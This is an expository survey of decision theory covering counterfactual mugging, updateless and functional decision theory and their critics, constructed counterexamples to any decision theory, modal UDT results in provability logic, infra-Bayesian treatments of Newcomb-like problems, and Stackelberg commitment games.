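In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The stakes and odds match those of Slepnev's bet on a digit of pi, so with a reliable predictor, a policy of paying is again worth $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing. If the prediction is right with probability p, paying is worth 5,000p − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − p), so paying has the higher expected value before the toss whenever p is above 0.505.

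An agent that has seen tails loses $100 by paying and gets nothing for it. *Two Types of Updatelessness* uses the term "mixed-upside" for such cases, where the agent would have gained only if things had turned out differently. In an "all-upside" case, the agent making the choice receives the gain. The value of a mixed-upside commitment depends entirely on the odds the agent assigned beforehand.

Whether an agent will commit to paying depends on its decision theory and on when it gets the chance to commit. The table follows LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory*.

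| When the agent can bind itself to pay | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor studies it | Binds | Binds |
| After the predictor studies it, before it sees the coin | Refuses | Binds |
| After it sees tails | Refuses | Refuses |

The evidential column assumes that the agent treats its choice as correlated with the forecast. Either agent might also pay if it suspected that it was the predictor's simulation, since its choice would then help cause the forecast.

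### Acting as if already bound

All these agents miss out because nobody offered them a binding device in time. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the need for one. According to LessWrong, an updateless agent behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make.

The ex ante value of a policy can be written like the sum in the last section, except that both parts of each term may now depend on the whole policy π:

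V(π) = Σ P(o | π) × U(o, π).

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent's policy affects the probability of seeing a full box. In counterfactual mugging, the policy does not affect the coin, but the payoff after heads depends on what the policy prescribes after tails. Choosing the best action after each observation therefore does not guarantee the highest expected payoff.

Dai's first version still chose actions one at a time, although it judged them by the prior. An example on LessWrong shows how this could go wrong. An agent sees a coin toss and picks $10 or $20, but gets nothing if it would have picked differently had the coin landed the other way. If it expects that it would have picked $10 after the other result, it picks $10 now. Dai's later version chooses a whole policy and always takes the $20.

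In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an agent that treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. If the predictor runs the same function to make its forecast, supposing a different output also means supposing a different forecast. The agent therefore one-boxes, even though the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty.

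These are separate ideas, and some problems need both. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a causal agent that chose whole policies would resist ordinary blackmail but would still pay a blackmailer who took its old code. To refuse him, it must also treat the old code's output and its own as the same. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion among researchers, uses "functional decision theory" as an umbrella term for approaches like Dai's. A version that updates on its observations is close to timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem but keeps its $100 after tails.

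Daniel Hintze's 2014 thesis, *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas*, compares decision procedures across decision problems. One procedure dominates another if it does well on every problem where the other does well, and also on some where the other does badly. Doing well means having the higher expected utility before the problem begins. Hintze argues that, by this definition, the timeless procedure dominates the causal and evidential ones, and the updateless procedure dominates the timeless one.

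Hintze assumes a class of problems called predictive dilemmas, where payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do and on other parties' forecasts of it, but not on how the agent reaches its decisions. Within this class, a causal agent does best when only its physical act affects the payoff. A timeless agent does best in those cases and also when payoffs depend on forecasts of what it would do in the situation it actually meets, as in Newcomb's problem. According to a glossary entry on the AI Alignment Forum, an updateless agent also does best when payoffs depend on what it would do after any observation, including observations it never makes. Counterfactual mugging is one such problem.

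Hintze's conclusion relies on measuring success before the problem begins. Someone who has just seen the coin land tails can accept the argument and still ask why the odds before the toss should matter now. The conclusion also depends on the chosen class of problems, which excludes those where someone penalises an agent for its decision theory.

### Riches, intentions and dispositions

One objection to the two-boxers' theory is that it leaves them poor, or as Greene (2018) puts it in *Success-First Decision Theories*, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" David Lewis had already answered in 1981 that the predictor set out to reward people it expected to choose irrationally. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty never had a million dollars to take, and a one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have left with $1,001,000.

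Greene also doubts that the riches vindicate evidential decision theory, because its success does not generalise. It fails, for example, when the boxes are transparent. Lewis's reply doesn't settle the matter in favour of causal decision theory either. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, defend two-boxing but reject the usual dominance argument for it, offering counterexamples to its main premise. Lewis's reply also doesn't count against early binding. A two-boxer who accepts the reply should still pay to become a one-boxer before the predictor arrives.

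The philosopher Gregory Kavka asked in 1983 whether an agent can get the benefit of a commitment just by forming an intention. In his toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, the agent intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness and no lasting harm. The agent keeps the money even if they don't drink the toxin. Kavka rules out side bets, hypnosis and other tricks that would bind the agent.

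If the agent would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness, intending to drink and then drinking is worth $990,000. Intending to drink and then not drinking would be worth the full million, but an agent cannot sincerely intend tonight to drink tomorrow if it foresees that it will have no reason to do so. Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just because having it would benefit them; they also need a reason to perform the act. A contract with a $20,000 penalty for not drinking would supply that reason, so Kavka had to forbid such contracts.

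The philosopher David Gauthier argued that if adopting a disposition is rational, acting on it can be rational too. Parfit disagreed. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to harm a man's children unless the man opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer move him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit held that taking the drug was rational but the man's actions under its influence were not.

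Gauthier's 1994 paper *Assure and Threaten*, which Soares and Fallenstein cite as a forerunner of choosing by policy, offers a narrower test. An agent should carry out a plan if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Drinking the toxin passes this test because the drinker ends up with $990,000 instead of nothing. Paying in counterfactual mugging after seeing tails fails it, because the agent ends up $100 worse off than if it had never had a policy of paying. The test therefore justifies following through when a commitment has only upside, but rules out the updateless answer to counterfactual mugging.

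### The critics of functional decision theory

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. The version here follows the tidier set-up in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* but keeps MacAskill's price of $100. The last person in the universe has to take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it visibly contains a bomb that will burn the person to death if they take it. A predictor, now dead, put the bomb there because it predicted that someone who saw a bomb in the left-hand box would take the right-hand one. If it had predicted that they would take the left-hand box anyway, it would have kept that box empty. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions.

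A functional decision theorist is supposed to go left and burn. MacAskill says this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, that someone who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one. But a policy of going right almost always costs $100, whereas a policy of going left kills the agent in one case in a trillion trillion and otherwise costs nothing. Going left is therefore the better policy ex ante for anyone who values their life at less than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

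*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* replies that Bomb adds only more extreme outcomes to counterfactual mugging. The two cases do share a structure, because paying $100 after tails also violates Guaranteed Payoffs. But someone who accepted that payment as a small loss for the sake of a good plan may reasonably change their mind when the plan requires their death. In practice, a person who saw the bomb should first doubt the stated error rate, since a bad predictor would be far more likely than a one-in-a-trillion-trillion accident.

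MacAskill also doubts that the theory gives definite advice. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. Whether the two calculators run the same algorithm depends on what the minus sign means in that country. If there is no further fact about which algorithm a machine runs, there may be no fact about whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts that the agent should two-box against the predictor who bases predictions on nationality.

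That concession leaves the theory covering fewer cases than a contract does. Commenters on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argue that a functional agent wouldn't even pay a human driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because a driver who reads faces isn't running the passenger's algorithm. One reply was that another human may still predict a human follower of the theory quite well. A contract can work whether or not the driver runs the passenger's algorithm, as long as the driver can read it.

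Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), focuses on the claim that agents who follow functional decision theory do better. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, with no chance of being blackmailed again. He thinks it would be insane to refuse on the grounds that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, because this person can no longer avoid blackmail. Among agents who already face the demand, those who pay do better, but agents known to refuse may do better over their whole lives because they receive fewer demands.

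A lifetime comparison does not always favour functional agents. In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing even in misery. Under the theory, he should therefore have children, which leaves him much worse off than a causal agent in his position. Binding himself would not help, because his father made the decision before he was born.

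Schwarz suggests changing an agent's preferences instead of its decision theory. Someone proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to giving in has an ordinary causal reason to refuse a blackmailer, and someone who cares about a twin's prison sentence has an ordinary causal reason to cooperate with the twin. Such preferences work as a commitment as long as others can detect them. They can also do harm, because if a blackmailer fails to predict the proud person's refusal and makes the threat, the proud person will accept ruin.

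### Separating the commitment from the rational act

In a recent exchange on LessWrong, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued that functional decision theory is ill-defined and gives absurd advice. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* responds to the charge of absurd advice by arguing that for each problem in which a predictor rewards people who would two-box elsewhere, one can construct another that rewards people who would one-box elsewhere. If both are equally likely, their effects cancel, and an agent who follows functional decision theory keeps its $999,000 advantage in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

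The argument depends heavily on weighting the two mirror-image predictors equally. They need not be equally common, and an agent that knows which is more common should use that knowledge. One commenter also objected that Newcomb's predictor is itself unfair, since it penalises people for choosing by causal expected utility.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* tries to avoid the dispute about rationality by proposing that people make a "great commitment" now to do, from then on, whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. They would then pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer without having to believe that either act is rational at the time. The post calls making this commitment tautologically beneficial, which is too strong if someone penalises the commitment or if the person judges poorly what would have been good. It leaves open the empirical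 question of whether anyone could keep such a commitment in a case like Bomb.

On MacAskill's view, defecting against a twin can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. *Coherent Care* argues against reconciling causal and functional decision theory by judging acts and policies separately. But causal and functional decision theorists would both buy an affordable binding device before a reliable forecast that takes the device into account.

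### When the coin is a digit of pi

Slepnev's bet on the millionth digit of pi is a counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin toss with a fact of arithmetic. With a real coin, the natural point from which to judge a policy is just before the toss. The digit of pi was always fixed, so the agent can only judge the policy from a state in which it had not yet calculated the digit. There are many such states, because an agent can know more or less arithmetic without knowing this digit.

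*Two Types of Updatelessness* presents the problem as a bet on whether a large number is prime. Suppose the number has a hundred digits. If it is not prime, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is prime, the agent gets $10,000, provided the agent would have paid the $100 had the number not been prime. If the predictor is accurate, paying is the better policy when the probability that the number is prime is above about 1 in 101. In the table, the number is composite but not divisible by 2 or 3.

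| What the agent takes into account | Probability of a prime | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it gives even odds | 1 in 2 | $4,950 |
| The number has a hundred digits | about 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| It is also odd | about 1 in 115 | −$12 |
| It is also not a multiple of 3 | about 1 in 77 | $32 |
| The result of a full test | 0 | −$100 |

The best policy changes from paying to refusing, back to paying, and then to refusing again. Every row except the last describes a state of ignorance the agent could have been in, so an agent instructed to do what it would have committed to earlier still doesn't know which row to use.

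One answer is to use the beliefs the agent started with. An agent that follows the best policy by its own prior has no reason to rewrite itself, which was much of the appeal of updatelessness. But its first beliefs about arithmetic may be very poor, and it would be stuck with them. In the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness*, one commenter proposed that the agent spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor program and then run it. Someone replied that the choice could be terrible after so little thought, but that an agent that thought for too long would already know the answer. Nobody in the discussion gave a rule for how long the agent should think.

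Another commenter there suggested looking at how the predictor chose the question. If the predictor searches for complicated false statements so that it can charge people for them, the agent should refuse, however uncertain the agent is about any one statement. If the predictor instead tosses a coin to decide whether an even or an odd digit triggers the demand for payment, the bet is fair before the toss whatever the digit is, and the problem becomes an ordinary counterfactual mugging. Adopting the predictor's beliefs would be a mistake, because the agent might then pay $10 for the sake of $1,000,000 in a world it had always considered extremely improbable.

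An agent also has trouble judging whether the calculation is hard. If it is too weak to work out the answer, it is probably also too weak to prove that no shortcut exists, so it cannot be sure how the predictor would have reasoned had the answer been different. It might still make a good guess, much as people trust codes that nobody has proved secure.

An actual commitment avoids much of this, because the agent makes it on a particular date and can judge it by what it knew then. An agent that instead relies on what it would have committed to also has to choose the date of that hypothetical commitment.

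## Being penalised for committing: counterexamples and what has been proved

Suppose a donor pays $100 only to agents that have not bound themselves to anything. An agent that has made a commitment, however sensible, ends up $100 poorer than one that has made none. Like the driver who refuses bound travellers, the donor is a counterexample to the claim that binding is never worse.

Donors could penalise any decision procedure in the same way. For any two procedures X and Y, there is a possible world where a donor pays $100 to everyone except users of X, and another where the donor leaves out users of Y instead. If nothing else is at stake, X does worse in the first world and Y does worse in the second, so no procedure dominates any other over all possible worlds.

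In *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critic of functional decision theory says the actual world penalises people who adopt the theory, because academic philosophers look down on them. The critic also imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes the theory. The reply is that someone could describe a similar world for any theory, so these worlds are no evidence against one in particular. That answers the critic, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to commit, because they may live in a world with a donor who penalises commitment. A commitment that is otherwise worth $30 is a mistake if the chance of meeting the donor is above 30%.

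### Committing as an act and as a way of deciding

The obvious fix is to say that committing in advance is best unless someone specifically punishes it. Whether this works depends on whether committing counts as one of the agent's acts.

Suppose it does. As with the driver, claim (a) still holds. The agent does best by following the policy it would have picked in advance, which is to stay uncommitted and take the $100. But claim (b), that adding a commitment stage never hurts, fails if the donor pays only people who have never had the chance to bind themselves.

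Now suppose committing is part of how an agent decides. Two agents ask a mind-reading donor for money in the same way. One has privately resolved always to follow a certain plan, the other has resolved nothing, and the donor pays only the second. A problem is fair if any two agents that act alike get the same outcome, however they reached their decisions. This problem is unfair because the agents acted alike but received different amounts, so it is not a counterexample if the claim is restricted to fair problems.

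The restriction depends on what counts as "acting alike". Signing a contract is an act, unlike making a private resolution, although both may lead to the same behaviour later. "Acting alike" must also cover what agents would do in situations they never meet. Otherwise counterfactual mugging would count as unfair, because two agents who both see heads do nothing, yet the predictor pays only the one who would have paid on tails.

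### Fair problems that defeat a theory

Even on fair problems, no decision theory always does best. The LessWrong contributor drnickbone showed this with two problems aimed at timeless decision theory, which one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

In the first problem, a predictor simulates a timeless agent facing this same problem. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxes and leaves it empty otherwise. The transparent box holds $1,000. A real timeless agent reasons that its choice must match the simulated agent's, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. A causal agent works out that the simulated agent one-boxed, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. If the transparent box held almost $1,000,000, the causal agent would get nearly twice as much as the timeless one.

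The second problem has ten boxes, and the agent may take one. The predictor works out how likely a timeless agent is to take each box and puts $1,000,000 in the least likely one, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. The timeless agent can do no better than pick at random, so all ten boxes tie, the money goes in box 1, and the agent wins one time in ten. Any other agent that can follow this reasoning takes box 1 and wins every time.

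*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) proves a related result that doesn't single out a particular decision theory. An observer assigns probabilities to which of n boxes an agent will choose. A predictor with the same information calculates those probabilities and makes the first box whose probability is at most 1/n the good one. There is always such a box, because n probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be above 1/n. The observer must then assign a probability of at least 1 − 1/n (99% with a hundred boxes) to the agent choosing a worse box than it could have.

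*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a simple way to construct a counterexample to any decision theory X. An agent may take one of two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 or an opaque one. The opaque box is empty if X permits taking it and contains $2,000 otherwise. The agent knows this rule.

| What X permits | Opaque box | A follower of X gets | A rival can get |
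|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 from the opaque box |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 from the transparent box |
| Either box | Empty | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 from the transparent box |

In the first two rows, a rival gets $1,000 more by doing the opposite of what X recommends. In the third, a rival that always takes the transparent box never gets less than a follower of X and may get more.

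It is hard to call this problem unfair, because every agent faces the same boxes with the same contents, and the payout depends only on which box the agent takes. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can complain that the predictor never gave them a full box to take, but a follower of X cannot make this complaint. The problem also doesn't require anyone to predict the agent. The person who fills the boxes only needs to work out what X permits, which must be possible if anyone is to use X.

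Skalse considers the reply that a follower of X and its rival face different problems. They have made the same observations in the same surroundings, but if they know which theories they follow, they hold different beliefs about what each choice would bring. If a decision problem includes the agent's beliefs, the comparison between them is invalid. But this reply also rules out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem. A causal agent and an evidential agent that know their own theories can predict their own choices and infer what is in the opaque box, so they too hold different beliefs. One-boxers could then no longer argue from the two-boxers' smaller winnings in those cases.

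Another reply is that X is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But the rival who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 hasn't made a mistake either. The rational choice would then depend on which theory an agent already follows, and Skalse doubts that this differs much from saying the two agents face different problems.

An agent can beat any one of these problems by committing in advance. If X permits only the transparent box, a follower of X who has committed to taking the opaque box collects $2,000, because the contents depend on X, not on who is choosing. But if we build this exception into the theory and call the result X+ ("follow X, but take the opaque box in the problem designed against X"), someone can design a new problem against X+. Someone can also design a problem against any general rule for when to commit,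 so no such rule gets the best result in every fair problem.

### The same argument in provability logic

Benja Fallenstein made the argument precise using provability logic, a formal language for statements about what a set of axioms can prove. Here the axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers, and □s means that Peano arithmetic proves the statement s.

An agent is a list of statements A₁, …, Aₘ, exactly one of which is true. Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i. A universe is a similar list U₁, …, Uₙ, where Uⱼ means that the jth-best outcome occurs.

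A decision problem P is a universe with a slot for an agent, so P(A) is the universe that results when agent A faces the problem. A decision theory T is an agent with a slot for a universe, so T(U) is what a follower of T does in universe U. A theory may refer to the universe only inside a □, which means the agent can look for proofs about its world but cannot run a copy of it. Since the world contains the agent, running it could lead to an endless loop.

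When theory T meets problem P, the agent and the universe must fit together:

A ↔ T(U) and U ↔ P(A).

The double arrow means the two lists agree item by item. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that such a pair exists and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. Every theory therefore has a definite action and outcome in every problem.

The formal version of fairness is extensionality. A problem is extensional if, for any two agents A and B,

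(A ↔ B) → (P(A) ↔ P(B)).

The problem is provably extensional if the logic can prove that two agents who take the same action get the same outcome.

To defeat a theory T, let B be the action that T takes in the problem we are about to define. This sounds circular, but the theorem about fitting pairs guarantees that a suitable B exists. The rule of the problem is then:

- an agent whose action differs from B gets the best outcome;
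- an agent whose action is B gets the second-best outcome.

The problem is provably extensional because B is fixed and the outcome depends only on whether the agent's action matches it. T takes B and gets the second-best outcome, while a theory that always takes some other action gets the best one.

Suppose there are two buttons, one paying $200 and the other $100. If T recommends the left button, the left button pays $100 and the right one pays $200. An outsider who knows this will press the right button. An agent who follows T cannot benefit from the same knowledge, because if T recommended the right button, that button would pay $100.

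### What a proof-searching agent can achieve

There is also a positive theorem about modal updateless decision theory (modal UDT), a version of updateless decision theory written in this language. Modal UDT goes through the outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome it goes through the actions in order. It takes the first action that it can prove implies that outcome. If it finds no such proof, it takes a default action.

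In the two-button problem designed against this agent when it uses Peano arithmetic alone, the agent can prove that its action matches the one the problem penalises, so it cannot get $200. It finds a proof that pressing the first button yields $100 and presses it, although the second button would have paid $200.

Suppose the agent has one more axiom, φ, which truthfully states that the first button pays $100 and the second $200. This stronger agent proves that pressing the second button yields $200, and presses it. Adding φ doesn't change the prizes, because the problem was designed against the weaker agent.

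The theorem generalises this. For every provably extensional problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs from Peano arithmetic plus φ, gets the best outcome any agent could get. The proof has five steps.

1. Because the problem is extensional, each action i leads to a single outcome f(i), whoever takes it.
2. Let φ be the statement that lists all these outcomes. It is true, so Peano arithmetic plus φ still proves only truths.
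3. Let j* be the best outcome that any action brings, and let i* be the first action that brings it. The agent can prove from φ and extensionality that taking i* leads to j*. If its search has not already stopped, it stops here.
4. Suppose the search stopped earlier, with a proof that some action i′ leads to an outcome j′. The agent would then take i′, and j′ would really occur, since the axioms prove only truths. But j′ cannot be better than j*, which is the best outcome available. If j′ is the same as j*, then i′ is an earlier action that brings the best outcome, and step 3 defined i* as the first.
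5. The agent therefore takes i* and gets j*.

The fourth step deals with a well-known problem. A false statement implies anything, so an agent that can prove it won't press a button can also prove that pressing it would bring any outcome. Such a proof could lead the agent to reject a good action. Modal UDT avoids this problem here by considering the best outcomes first, because a proof that it won't take some action would then lead it to take an action its axioms had ruled out.

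Another safeguard is called playing chicken with the universe. If the agent proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action at once, so reliable axioms can never yield such a proof. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen shows that this is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour for a class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs. According to the note *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, the positive theorem should also hold for agents with this safeguard.

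The two theorems are compatible because we can find a suitable φ for any given problem, but no single φ suits every problem. Once we fix the axioms, the theory is definite, and someone can design a problem against it.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* explains that a strong enough consistency axiom can take the place of extra axioms that list the prizes. The weakest of these states that Peano arithmetic does not prove a contradiction. The next states that it does not prove that it proves a contradiction, and so on. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes an "escalating" agent that moves to a stronger axiom each time its search for a proof fails. If the agent stops after a fixed number of steps, Fallenstein's argument still covers it, so a problem can be designed against it too.

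A stronger version of the theorem says that modal UDT does at least as well as a particular rival on a provably extensional problem if modal UDT's axioms are true and can prove which action the rival takes and what outcome follows. By extensionality, modal UDT can then prove that taking the same action would bring it the same outcome. Its search therefore stops at that action unless it has already found one that is at least as good.

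This supports the common reply that, in problems designed against a theory, the loser merely had less computing power. To beat the timeless agent at the ten boxes, a rival has to work out what the timeless agent would do and then think a little further. Unsurprisingly, an agent with eleven years to think can beat one with ten. If someone told the loser what the winner does, the loser could do the same.

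The reply is convincing for modal UDT, but it changes what the theorem guarantees. An agent with an extra axiom follows a slightly different theory, and the guarantee applies only if the agent's axioms are strong enough for the problem it meets. A practical agent can't be sure of that in advance. Still, this is a mild failure, because the agent gets $100 instead of $200 but isn't led to give up money it could have kept by walking away.

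### When the predictor looks for proofs

The positive theorem no longer holds when the outcome depends on what someone can prove about the agent. Consider two worlds in which the agent can press a button or leave it alone. In the first, a predictor pays if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent presses the button. In the second, the predictor pays if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't. An agent that always presses wins in the first world and one that never presses wins in the second, but no modal decision theory wins in both.

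The reason is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every statement of the form □s would be true. A modal theory refers to the world only through such statements, so an agent following it would do the same thing in both worlds. Therefore, if the agent acts differently in the two worlds, Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Peano arithmetic can prove this implication. To win in both worlds, the agent would need Peano arithmetic to prove that it presses in one and doesn't press in the other. Peano arithmetic would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible.

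These problems aren't extensional, meaning that the payoff depends on more than what the agent does. Two agents may both press the button, but if Peano arithmetic can prove it of only one of them, only that one gets paid. The predictor pays agents whose behaviour it can verify, whichever decision theory they use. Lenders and business partners do the same when they ask for a contract. An owner who knows which world the agent will enter can therefore do better by fixing its action in advance than by letting it work out what to do, because the fixed agent is easier to predict.

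### Agent simulates predictor

In "agent simulates predictor", the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has much less computing power than the agent. The agent can simulate the predictor and find out whether the opaque box is full. It then treats the contents as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but it can work out by general reasoning that an agent like this will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

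If the agent had bound itself to one-box before running the simulation, and the predictor could verify the commitment, it would have received $1,000,000. The agent loses $999,000 because it can learn something and cannot be trusted to ignore it. This is a believable case in which not committing is much worse, even though nobody penalises or rewards a way of deciding for its own sake.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses the same difficulty for agents that become better informed as they calculate. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. An agent using one may not yet know the result of some calculation but foresee that it will take a prize of 10 whatever the result is. It might still want to commit now to taking a prize of 5, because of how others respond to what it would do in each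 case. The post compares this to keeping secrets. Someone who refuses to answer a question even when they have nothing to hide may be thought less of, but their refusals then give nothing away when they do have a secret.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski 2017) proposes that the agent choose its policy early, after only a little calculation, and then follow it as it learns more. In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the agent would choose before it knew what the predictor was going to do. It could then see that one-boxing policies are associated with full boxes, and a predictor weaker than the full agent but stronger than its early stage could work out which policy the agent chose.

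This involves the same trade-off as the bet on a digit of pi, between choosing too early with poor beliefs and waiting until the answer is known. One reader asked whether the agent could start from its beliefs at an even earlier time, but someone then has to choose that time. The timing of a real commitment matters too, because whoever makes it must know enough to choose well and act before the predictor does.

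Later work has looked for conditions under which an agent would not want to replace its own way of deciding. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a property "tiles" when agents maintain it over time. Earlier researchers studied agents that had to prove that their actions would meet some standard, and ran into Löb's theorem, which severely limits how far a system of axioms can be used to prove that its own proofs are reliable. Demski and colleagues instead consider agents that maximise expected utility, and sketch basic tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory. An agent whose decision procedure tiles has no reason to bind itself to a different one, though it may still need to show others a commitment they can check.

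### Infra-Bayesian results

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making for agents that can't settle on one probability distribution. The agent keeps a set of distributions and chooses the policy with the best worst case. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* applies the theory to predictors by including every forecast the predictor might have made. If the agent acts against a forecast, the model treats that branch as a contradiction and removes its probability, so it adds nothing to the expected loss. A policy's worst case therefore depends mainly on the forecasts it would not contradict. In Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes because a one-boxer can ignore the possibility that the predictor expected two-boxing.

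The model also gives the right answer in a problem called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict whether the owner would pay, sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. An owner who would pay gets the letter whenever the house has no termites, and loses $10,990 on average (99% of $1,000 plus 1% of $1,000,000). An owner who would refuse loses $10,000 on average.

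An evidential agent that receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there are no termites. Before any letter arrives, it would pay up to $990 to commit itself to refusing. A causal agent refuses without a prior commitment, although it does badly in Newcomb's problem. The infra-Bayesian agent makes the better choice in both problems and also pays in counterfactual mugging, without a prior commitment in any of them.

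*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent of this type in simulations of Newcomb's problem with predictors of varying accuracy. With the prizes used, one-boxing is better when the predictor is more than 55% accurate, and two-boxing is better below that. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the better policy and earned the corresponding reward. It had full information about the rewards, so the experiment tests whether it can choose well once it understands the problem, not how it would come to understand it.

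The approach fails in one version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A perfect predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. The infra-Bayesian agent has to allow for a predictor that expected it to take both. In that case the large box is empty, so the agent can never prove the forecast wrong. The worst case is therefore an empty box whatever the agent's policy, and the agent gets only $1,000 when $1,000,000 was available.

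This problem violates the pseudocausality condition. A problem satisfies the condition if it has an optimal policy π* such that any other policy is also optimal if it agrees with π* in every situation that can arise under that other policy. In the transparent problem, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the large one full never sees it full. Everything it actually does is consistent with an optimal policy, yet it gets at most $1,000.

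If the problem repeats, a small rate of predictor error removes the difficulty. Suppose that, with probability ε, the predictor fills the large box for an agent it expects to take both. Each time this happens, the agent can contradict the forecast by taking only the large box. After n rounds, the possibility that the predictor has expected two-boxing every time has (1 − ε)ⁿ of its original weight. With an error rate of 1%, that is about 37% after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 460. With enough rounds, one-boxing on seeing a full box becomes the best policy in the model as well.

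The general theorem is that if a problem satisfies pseudocausality and repeats indefinitely, the best result in the infra-Bayesian model approaches the best possible result as the agent becomes more patient. A policy that is nearly optimal in the model is then nearly optimal in the real problem. The theorem guarantees much less for an agent that faces a predictor only once.

Researchers have also used this framework to ask when an agent would want to be bound, by adding options that each bind the agent to a policy at the start of a problem. A decision theory is stable under precommitment if staying unbound is always among its best choices. Evidential decision theory is not stable in XOR blackmail, nor is causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem. An idealised form of the infra-Bayesian rule is stable whenever the problem satisfies pseudocausality. This result assumes that binding oneself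 to a policy leads to the same outcomes as following it unbound, so it doesn't cover the donor who pays only unbound agents.

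## Committing first against an opponent who responds

The donors and predictors in the last two sections follow fixed rules, but an opponent with their own aims sees a commitment and then responds in whatever way suits them best. The player who commits is the leader, and the one who responds is the follower. Game theorists call these Stackelberg games, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied two firms choosing how much to produce.

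If a game has two players and the follower sees the leader's commitment before responding, a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game without commitment, apart from a complication when the follower has several equally good responses. This guarantee can fail if the leader can only commit to a pure strategy, if there is a third player, or if the follower has trouble seeing the commitment.

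### An inspector and a seller

An inspector decides whether to inspect a firm, and the firm decides whether to comply with a rule or cheat. The inspector's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Firm complies | Firm cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Don't inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| Inspect | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

If both choose at the same time, no pair of non-random choices is stable. An inspector who was sure the firm would comply would stop inspecting, and the firm would then cheat. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players randomise. The inspector inspects with probability 1/10, so the firm's expected payoff from cheating is 9/10 × 10 − 1/10 × 90 = 0, the same as from complying. The firm cheats with probability 1/5, so the inspector's expected payoff is −2 with or without an inspection.

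Suppose the inspector can instead commit to inspecting slightly more than one time in ten. Cheating now has a negative expected payoff, so the firm always complies. The inspector's only loss comes from the inspections themselves, so its expected payoff is close to −1/10.

The commitment hardly changes the inspection rate, but it does change how the firm responds. Without a commitment, full compliance can't last, because the inspector would take advantage of it by not inspecting. The commitment removes that option.

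In another game, a seller chooses the quality of a product and a buyer decides whether to buy it without being able to check. The seller's payoff is listed first.

| | Buys | Doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Low quality | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

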